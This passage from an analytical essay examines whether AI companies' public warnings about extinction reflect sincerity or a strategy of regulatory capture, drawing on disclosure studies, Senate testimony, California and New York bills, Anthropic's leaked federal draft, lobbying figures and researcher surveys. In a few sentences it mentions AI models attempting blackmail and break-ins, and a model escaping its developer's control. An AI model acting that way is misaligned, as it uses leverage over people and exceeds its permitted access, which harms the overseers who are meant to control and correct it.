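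The researchers collected each company's annual report and anything else in which it discussed AI risks, 539 documents in all. They searched the documents for keywords about AI and its risks. A language model then compared the matching passages with a standard list of 24 risks, and people checked every result. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response. The researchers also emailed the companies they could reach and invited them to correct the record, but only 16 replied.

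Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a likely range of 54% to 70%. This implies a figure of about 65% for the companies below the top 100. Five risks made up over half of all acknowledgments: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

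Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the judgements of 272 specialists in AI risk. Several of the dangers the specialists thought most severe were almost absent from the documents, including the concentration of power among those who control AI and companies competing at the expense of safety. Even among companies that develop general-purpose AI, only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, while 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination.

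This doesn't fit well with the idea that the industry as a whole talks about the far future to distract people from present harms, because the large listed developers did the opposite in their public documents. But the study covers only listed companies, so it leaves out the two that critics accuse most often, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private when the researchers drew their sample. The 15% and 85% also probably describe a small group, since few of the world's largest companies develop general-purpose models. Silence is ambiguous too, because a company may take a risk seriously without talking about it.

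Annual reports show a similar pattern. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025), whose work the MIT study cites, examined the reports that US-listed companies must file. A growing number of companies disclosed AI risks, but they mostly discussed legal trouble and competition. Those are dangers to the company and its shareholders, the kind of risk the form is meant to cover. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's S-1 and proposes a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

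Executives can say things in speeches that their lawyers leave out of reports. The table compares what leaders of the main companies have said publicly about extinction.

| Company | What it mainly sells | What its leaders have said about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | Amodei signed the 2023 statement and repeats the warning often |
| OpenAI | AI models | Altman signed, then said that November he didn't think everyone would die |
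| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which mainly sells advertising | Hassabis signed |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Rocket launches and satellite internet | Musk has put the risk as high as 20% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Two senior executives signed |
| Meta | Advertising | Its leaders did not sign, and Zuckerberg once asked Musk to tone down his warnings |
| Nvidia | Chips | No explicit warning from its chief executive when Lovely checked in 2024 |
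| Amazon | Online shopping and cloud computing | No explicit warning from its chief executive when Lovely checked in 2024 |

Nvidia's silence is particularly hard to explain under the advertising theory. It sells chips to nearly every developer, so it would profit from anything that made customers and investors more excited about AI. Yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't even expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run other companies' models and would benefit in much the same way.

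Critics can reply that a niche brand gains from fear in a way that a conglomerate can't. A small maker of organic baby food can advertise by talking about pesticides, but a supermarket that sells both organic and conventional food would frighten customers away from most of its shelves. Similarly, Anthropic can present itself as the careful choice among AI companies, whereas Meta, by warning about AI, would only worry the users and politicians its advertising business depends on.

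The reply is sound economics and rescues part of the charge, but it changes the claim from "fear sells AI" to "fear sells one careful brand of AI." The comparison with an organic food company is also imperfect, because that company warns about other people's vegetables. Anthropic does suggest that less careful developers are more dangerous, but it also publishes its own models' attempts at blackmail and told investors about their break-ins. The advantage of such warnings should also shrink as the careful brand grows. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic now has a lot of its own business to lose by frightening people, and the mild sentence about extinction in its S-1 may be an early sign of that.

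Leaders' beliefs about the danger explain much of the same pattern. Altman, Amodei and Musk were discussing it before they had AI companies to promote, while most of the quiet companies are run by people who weren't. Google DeepMind is the most useful case for telling the two explanations apart, because its parent conglomerate has a lot to lose if customers and politicians are frightened. Under the niche explanation, Hassabis would be expected to keep quiet, but he signed the statement on extinction.

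## What companies ask of lawmakers

When a company that warns about AI tells lawmakers what to do about it, outsiders can compare the request with the company's interests. We would expect a company that uses warnings to capture its regulators to ask for rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and a company that means its warnings to accept rules that bind it, even inconvenient ones.

A rule that applies equally to every company can still shut out small rivals. Suppose a law makes every developer pay for a safety audit costing $5 million a year. A start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half its sales revenue on the audit, while a company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.05%. If lawmakers exempt companies with sales below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and no covered company pays more than 1% of its sales. The exemptions a company asks for are therefore much better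 evidence of whether it is seeking an advantage over small rivals than a general statement that it welcomes regulation.

An industry can also block regulation altogether. The best-known theory of capture, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, described established firms using strict rules to keep newcomers out. Researchers now also call it capture when an industry's influence leaves the public with weak rules or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues used this broader definition in 17 interviews with experts in government, universities and think tanks for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

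Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said developers had no profitable business to protect yet, and the other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason has weakened since the interviews took place in early 2024, because AI companies now have very large sales to protect. The lobbying the experts described mostly happens in private, so the study is better evidence of what informed outsiders feared than of what companies did.

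### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

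Licensing is the standard tool for keeping newcomers out, but Altman asked for a threshold below which developers would not need a licence. He told senators that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale. The threshold would have protected a student with a small model, but it would have given less protection to a company about to catch up with OpenAI. Licensing could have been hardest on a company like Meta that gives powerful models away, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

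At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI instead of rules on the technology itself. IBM mostly sold AI to businesses and supported open models. Each company recommended the kind of rule it could most easily accept, as either a sincere or a strategic executive might.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from this hearing and five others that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept repeating and senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Altman, for example, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. In the next hearing, Senator Richard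 Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach thinks the three ideas, none of which is about danger, together helped make stricter rules seem unworkable or un-American. This fits poorly with the view that the industry manages lawmakers mainly by frightening them. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but still said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

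The study is weaker on where senators got these ideas. Senator Cory Booker said in the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, but the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image didn't speak until the third. Leach also writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her list labels only eight of the 21 only as industry representatives. The others included well-known critics of the companies, such as Gary Marcus and Margaret Mitchell.

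### Reassurance in Brussels

Eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within two days. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high risk", the Act's most heavily regulated category short of a ban. The journalist Billy Perrigo published the paper in Time in June 2023.

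OpenAI sent the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so it did not make opposite requests at the same time. The paper is relevant to the charge that developers used warnings of extinction to distract Europe from regulating present harms. Kayser-Bril suspects that executives found this tactic worked in 2023. But when OpenAI wanted lighter obligations in Brussels, it argued that its product was less dangerous than officials thought.

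Companies that said little about extinction lobbied in Brussels too. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned the French developer Mistral, which employed a former minister, Cédric O, to seek an exemption from the Act. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the law because it was "critically important to AI innovation", and the EU granted a version of that exemption. In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with the industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

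Altman later dropped his own proposal for a licensing agency. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He could cite new Chinese competition as a reason. But a month later he wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started, and by his 2023 reasoning that was when a licensing agency would matter most. Asking for one in 2023 had carried little risk for OpenAI, since Congress was nowhere near creating it.

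### The first bill that could have passed

California's SB 1047 was a much better test, because the legislature passed it in August 2024 and it needed only the governor's signature to become law. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

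| Company or person | Position on SB 1047 | Public warnings about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it, saying that such rules belonged to the federal government | Altman signed the 2023 statement |
| Google | Opposed it | Hassabis signed |
| Meta | Opposed it, especially for its effect on open models | Its leaders did not sign |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Amodei signed |
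| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Said California should probably pass it | Has put the risk as high as 20% |

The $100 million threshold meant that the bill's costs would fall almost entirely on the richest developers, and most of them fought it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is very critical of the industry, wrote that large parts of it pushed against even this narrow bill "with all their might". Their opposition is strong evidence, at least for 2024, against the version of the charge in which big companies warn about catastrophe to get a government-protected cartel, with rules that only they can afford.

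OpenAI's opposition to the bill also casts doubt on its sincerity, because Altman had asked for audits and safety standards and the bill contained both. OpenAI's argument that national rules would be better than fifty sets of state rules was reasonable, but no national rules were on offer. The same doubt applies less strongly to Google, since Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction but had not made Altman's detailed requests.

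The bill Musk supported would have applied to his own company, xAI, which was training models of the size it covered. But he was also suing OpenAI at the time and would have been glad to see it slow down, and his support consisted of a post that took little effort to write.

### "Too prescriptively, too early"

Anthropic's role is harder to judge. In July 2024 the company asked California legislators to remove a planned regulator from the AI safety bill SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. The legislature adopted much of this, and in August Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

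Amodei gave his own account in a long post in December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) summarised in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案*. He wrote that he had concluded Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and the others hated it. So he sketched several alternative structures for the bill himself, discussed them with Wiener's team, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor. His account flatters him, and he wrote it two years after the events in reply to a critic. But it fits the letters, and it describes a great deal of work for a law that would have applied to his own company.

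The amendments also made the law less burdensome for Anthropic. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines one of the company's arguments, that the newness of the science of testing AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also told the American government in 2023 that the science was "nascent".

Yew and Judge read company statements, safety frameworks and submissions to governments alongside the laws they dealt with, and describe how such an argument can go round in a circle:

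1. Companies promise voluntarily that if tests show a model to be dangerous, they will add safeguards.
2. They present the tests as rigorous enough for the public to rely on these promises.
3. When a legislature proposes binding rules, they reply that the tests are too immature to write into law.
4. They and governments then pay for more research on tests, which makes the voluntary promises look more rigorous.

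The second and third steps are in tension but don't quite contradict each other, and a company that uses both can put off regulation for years. A doctor may trust a new test enough to use it with care and still not want a law that fixes its cut-off point. Yew and Judge don't argue that safety research is useless or that companies do it in bad faith. They chose examples to illustrate how safety work can be used against regulation, so their paper can't show how often companies use it that way or whether lawmakers gave in because of it.

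### Laws that spare small firms

After the veto, Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* that developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

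Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. When New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act that December, both companies expressed support while asking for a national law.

According to Bruce Yandle, exemptions for established firms and stricter rules for new ones are clues that a law has a "bootlegger", a supporter who profits from it. SB 53 and RAISE do the reverse, placing few duties on a new company until it is large. But Anthropic gave up little by supporting them, because it already published a safety framework and tested its models. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors have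 to spend as much as it does. Under SB 53, those competitors were rich companies such as Meta and xAI. This would be a self-interested reason to support the law, but the same requirements would also make those competitors safer, which is how Amodei's "Race to the Top" is supposed to work.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark's essay about fear of AI, and he said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

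Amodei answered a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also wrote that the company had long preferred a national standard.

Sacks was largely right that Anthropic was influencing state laws. In his December 2026 post, Amodei said that after SB 53 the company had pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that he believed it had played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that this was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But Sacks offered no good evidence for his other claim, that these laws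 kept start-ups out, and their thresholds suggest otherwise.

Scholars disagree about how likely such moats are. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), treats capture as a serious risk of safety regulation. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), expects laws written for a new technology to entrench its largest companies, because those companies care intensely about the details while the burden on everyone else is spread across many people. He would rather rely on old, general laws against fraud and injury. Both writers offer reasons to expect capture rather than evidence of it in a particular AI law.

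*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, and emphasizing the danger of moats would have helped its case. Yet it describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for them in recent decades, and is more concerned about professions such as law and medicine using an AI regulator to protect themselves. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026) urges policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but the danger it describes is large AI companies and governments joining forces.

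### The fight over state laws

Several large developers have tried to cancel strict state rules on AI, which they would have little reason to do if they wanted strict rules as a barrier to competitors. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for a federal policy that would override state AI laws. Lobbyists for some of the largest technology companies supported a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May and the Senate removed in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

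Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", and proposed a national law that would make developers publish their safety tests. This put him at odds with the government and most of his industry on a question that mattered to both. Four months later, Sacks attacked Anthropic. Opposing the ban was a poor way to win influence in Washington, if that was his aim.

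Both sides also spent money on politics. The table shows each company's disclosed spending on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. The figures cover all of a company's lobbying, which for Meta includes many subjects besides AI.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | About 3 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | About 3 |
| Meta | 19 | 24 | About 26 |

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light national rules in place of state ones, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act as a New York legislator. OpenAI said it supported that law, even though its president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

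In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. A company that cared only about publicity could have spent less and annoyed fewer politicians. But Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors the same week, so the gift was a small sacrifice. It also won the company allies, who would be useful whatever its motive.

Money helps companies get access to lawmakers more than it helps them produce good evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether businesses were overwhelming officials with technical information, which is one way an industry can capture a regulator. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments that people and organisations sent to ten federal agencies on 40 AI policies. They used a language model to extract every source the comments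 cited, after checking its accuracy against comments they had marked up by hand.

In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through the information it provides. They did not record what each comment asked for or whether the agency agreed, and many of the businesses in their study don't develop AI. A company that can telephone a governor, as Amodei did, may not need to cite many sources in a written comment. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington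 in 2023.

### The bill Amodei had not read

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

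Congress already had a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the two:

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 | Overridden | Overridden, and states and their courts also lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
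| Company security, escaped models and AI that does AI research | Weaker provisions | Better provisions |

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would have given no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. The court would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

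Developers could have paid the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits". Yew and Judge had warned of this a year earlier, comparing AI evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate their own bonds.

Critics complained that the draft was too weak and would stop states from doing better. They didn't complain that it would crush start-ups or ban open models, and its evaluations would have applied to Anthropic, so it was not a barrier against competitors. But it would have cancelled the Illinois law that Anthropic had helped to pass three months before the leak. If Congress had adopted the draft, this would have been regulatory capture in the broader sense that Wei and colleagues use.

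Hashim argues that Anthropic was protecting itself after the government had punished it. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk that year, which gave it good reason to want a judge to check an angry official's power over it. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against the company than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. The fear was understandable, but a law that makes it hard to block Anthropic's models unfairly also makes it hard to block dangerous models from any developer.

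Anthropic has changed how it explains its draft bill. In October a spokesperson said the bill contained proposals the company had advocated since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then wrote that the bill left out things Anthropic wants in law, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. He admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a bill a company gives Congress shows what the company is asking for, and that other people's demands will start from there.

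In December Amodei added that some congressional offices had asked for the legislative text, that his team had exceeded its task, and that he had not read the text, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He took responsibility for the mistakes and said that in a serious attempt to pass a law he would have read every word twice. If his account is true, it makes a deliberate plot by Amodei less likely, but it doesn't excuse the company, because the offices that received the draft had no way of knowing he hadn't read it.

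Amodei's post persuaded few of his critics. One of them, quoted by 凤凰网, asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American laws. A week earlier, Amodei had again asked the government to apply his proposals to every frontier developer. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

### Company by company

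The companies have behaved too differently for one judgement to fit the whole industry. The judgements in the last column cover only their requests to lawmakers, and a company could deserve a different one for its products or fundraising.

| Company | Rules it asked for or accepted | Rules it resisted | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences (2023), the amended RAISE Act (2025) | High-risk status in the EU (2022), SB 1047 (2024), approval before release (2025) | Cheap talk: it welcomed regulation in general and resisted most strict versions |
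| Anthropic | The amended SB 1047 (2024), SB 53 (2025), audits in Illinois (2026) | Penalties before harm occurs (2024), broad federal power to block models (2026) | Sincerity, limited by what the company could live with |
| Google | The EU's code of practice (2025) | SB 1047 (2024), separate state laws (2025) | Ordinary corporate resistance, despite Hassabis's signature |
| Meta | Few | SB 1047 (2024), the EU's code of practice (2025) | Ordinary corporate resistance, with no warnings to contradict it |
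| xAI | SB 1047 (2024), the safety chapter of the EU's code (2025) | The rest of the EU's code (2025) | Sincerity or rivalry with OpenAI; there are too few cases to tell |

The answer also depends on the year. In 2023, when Congress had no serious bill, asking for regulation carried little risk, and Altman asked for a lot. In 2024 a California bill included some of what he had described, and OpenAI opposed it. By 2025 the federal government was hostile to AI regulation, so supporting it was riskier, but Anthropic still did. Its support is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Altman's testimony. The 2026 draft weakens that evidence, because Anthropic privately circulated something milder than one would expect from its speeches when it had a real chance of influencing a national law.

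Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that many companies supported AI regulation much less in private than in public. That fits the record better than Andreessen's cartel theory. The companies that warned about extinction mostly wanted light rules, as did companies that gave no such warning, though Anthropic wanted somewhat heavier ones.

The Anthropic requests that best fit the cartel theory are outside the safety bills. Amodei has campaigned for years for limits on selling advanced chips to China. These limits hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, some of which give their models away, and cost Anthropic very little. Under his pacing plan, the leading companies would also agree on how fast to improve their products, which would be illegal in most industries. He gives reasons of safety and national security for both requests, and they may be good reasons. But lawmakers concerned about self-interest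 have more reason to examine these two requests than SB 53.

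## Researchers without a stake, and employees who gave one up

If executives fear AI mainly because fear is good for business, people who earn nothing from the business should fear it less. Thousands of AI researchers work at universities and gain nothing when an AI company sells more. A few others had a financial stake and gave it up. Their views can help show whether the fear depends on who pays the researcher, though they can't settle whether AI is dangerous.

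### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Defenders of the companies usually cite AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's 2024 round, in which everyone surveyed had published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. According to Alexander, over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of most of its power. He adds that most were academics with no company affiliation.

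Critics prefer a survey from University College London (UCL) that took place the same year. Nature reported its main finding in April 2026: only 3% of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry. The full results are in O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 1,580 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered the question about worries |
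| How researchers found them | Leading AI conferences and journals | Papers in an online archive, 2020 to 2024 |
| Payment | About $50 each | None |
| Response rate | 15% in the similar 2023 round | 7.6% |
| Question | How likely is extinction or something as bad? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Over half said at least 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

The two teams have criticised each other's methods. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives UCL's response rate as 4%, while UCL gives 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people UCL wrote to started the survey and about 4% ended up in the final data. AI Impacts' response rate of 15% also counts everyone who entered an answer, and 14% reached the last question. Its response rate was therefore higher than UCL's on either measure.

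O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation concerned with existential risk runs the AI Impacts survey, and that asking for a probability hides how unsure people are. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in an earlier round because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

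AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that its survey result doesn't depend on worried people being more likely to respond. Its invitations mention "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Only about 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

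Worried people can skew a survey when respondents choose whether to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. The median answer was around 50% before anyone had spoken.

### Why both can be right

The UCL survey asked researchers what worries them most about AI, while AI Impacts asked how likely AI is to end humanity. If every researcher thought that AI had a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 90% chance of flooding the internet with lies, all of them might still write "misinformation" in the UCL survey.

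An earlier AI Impacts survey, which also covered ordinary harms, suggests that something like this is happening. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. Of these, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger on the list. Manipulation of public opinion came next, at 79%. Yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%.

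UCL's 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. One researcher's first attempt produced 65 categories, and the final list had 51. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came to only 10.6%. Another 4% of respondents worried about aligning or controlling AI, and 1% about people losing their power to make decisions. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 8.4%, or less if some answers counted in more than one category. That is more than twice the headline figure, though still a small minority. Other worries also grow when combined, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of bad use of AI.

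The UCL result is still evidence against the more dramatic reading of the AI Impacts figures. Someone who seriously believed there was a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying would probably mention it when asked for their greatest worry. Perhaps many researchers write down 5% or 10% without quite believing it.

The 2023 survey contains good evidence for that suspicion. AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. Another group, asked only about cases where this happened because people failed to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second figure should be smaller, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not expert forecasters and that wording affects their answers.

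Researchers who have hardly thought about the subject give the same 5% as everyone else, which is a little suspicious. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against bias in who responds, and it is, but 5% may also be the number people choose when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so further thought doesn't seem to make the worry go away.

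Together, the surveys suggest that many researchers outside the AI companies think a catastrophe is possible, but few spend much time worrying about it. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. The fear didn't originate with executives, though they talk about it far more than a typical researcher would.

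Researchers' support for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. That year, only 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic, and 39% preferred faster progress. A survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

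### Does the employer make a difference?

The most direct test is to compare researchers in industry with those at universities. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that in the UCL survey, the share who worried most about extinction was about the same in both groups. AI Impacts found in 2023 that both groups had a median estimate of at least 5%.

We would expect this result if the warnings were sincere, and it counts against the view that the fear comes from commercial interest. But the test is rough. "Industry" includes a bank's data scientists as well as OpenAI's staff. About 23% of UCL's respondents worked in companies or government, so perhaps 30 people in that group named existential risk. That is too few to detect a moderate difference, and the survey can't separate out the handful who might work for frontier developers.

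UCL did find one difference that commercial interest could explain. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%), which is surprising if they profit from hype.

Respondents' beliefs about the technology mattered more than their employer. Half of UCL's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Among them, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable. Researchers who expect very powerful machines are more likely to fear them, regardless of employer. The chief executives of frontier developers all expect such machines, which partly explains why they sound more alarmed than most professors.

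People further from the field were less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median among 88 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was 0.38%. Superforecasters' status and careers don't depend on AI being important, so the gap fits the theory that such interests inflate experts' fear. But the gap could also exist because AI experts know more about AI. The study took place before ChatGPT, when the experts had much less evidence to show the superforecasters.

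### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind modern AI. They understand the technology about equally well, but Hinton and Bengio warn that it could lead to human extinction, while LeCun dismisses that risk.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think general AI was decades away and no longer did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Alexander cites Hinton as an expert with no ties to a big company, but that has been true only since he resigned, after ten years at Google. Still, he was 75 and already famous when he left, so a warning could do little for his career, and it reflected badly on his life's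 work.

Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal while many of his colleagues joined technology companies. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He has since started a non-profit, LawZero, to develop safer kinds of AI. His present work therefore depends on donors who take the danger seriously, but he was warning about AI before he started it.

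LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, according to the list of estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). He thinks that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build safety into whatever replaces them. Before the rapid progress of 2026, many in the field shared his doubts about current methods. In a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up those methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

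LeCun also runs an AI company worth about $3 billion, as Alexander points out. His company is working on an alternative to language models, so it benefits if investors believe language models have no future. Any AI company also benefits if governments believe the technology is safe. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his financial interest would have to dismiss LeCun's reassurances for the same reason.

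LeCun deserves the same treatment the defenders ask for Amodei. He dismissed the fear years before he founded his company, though he was working for Meta at the time, which also had reasons to prefer light regulation. Of these three men, only LeCun runs a company, and he is the one who isn't worried. The self-interest charge would lead us to expect the opposite, but three people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

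### A resignation in September

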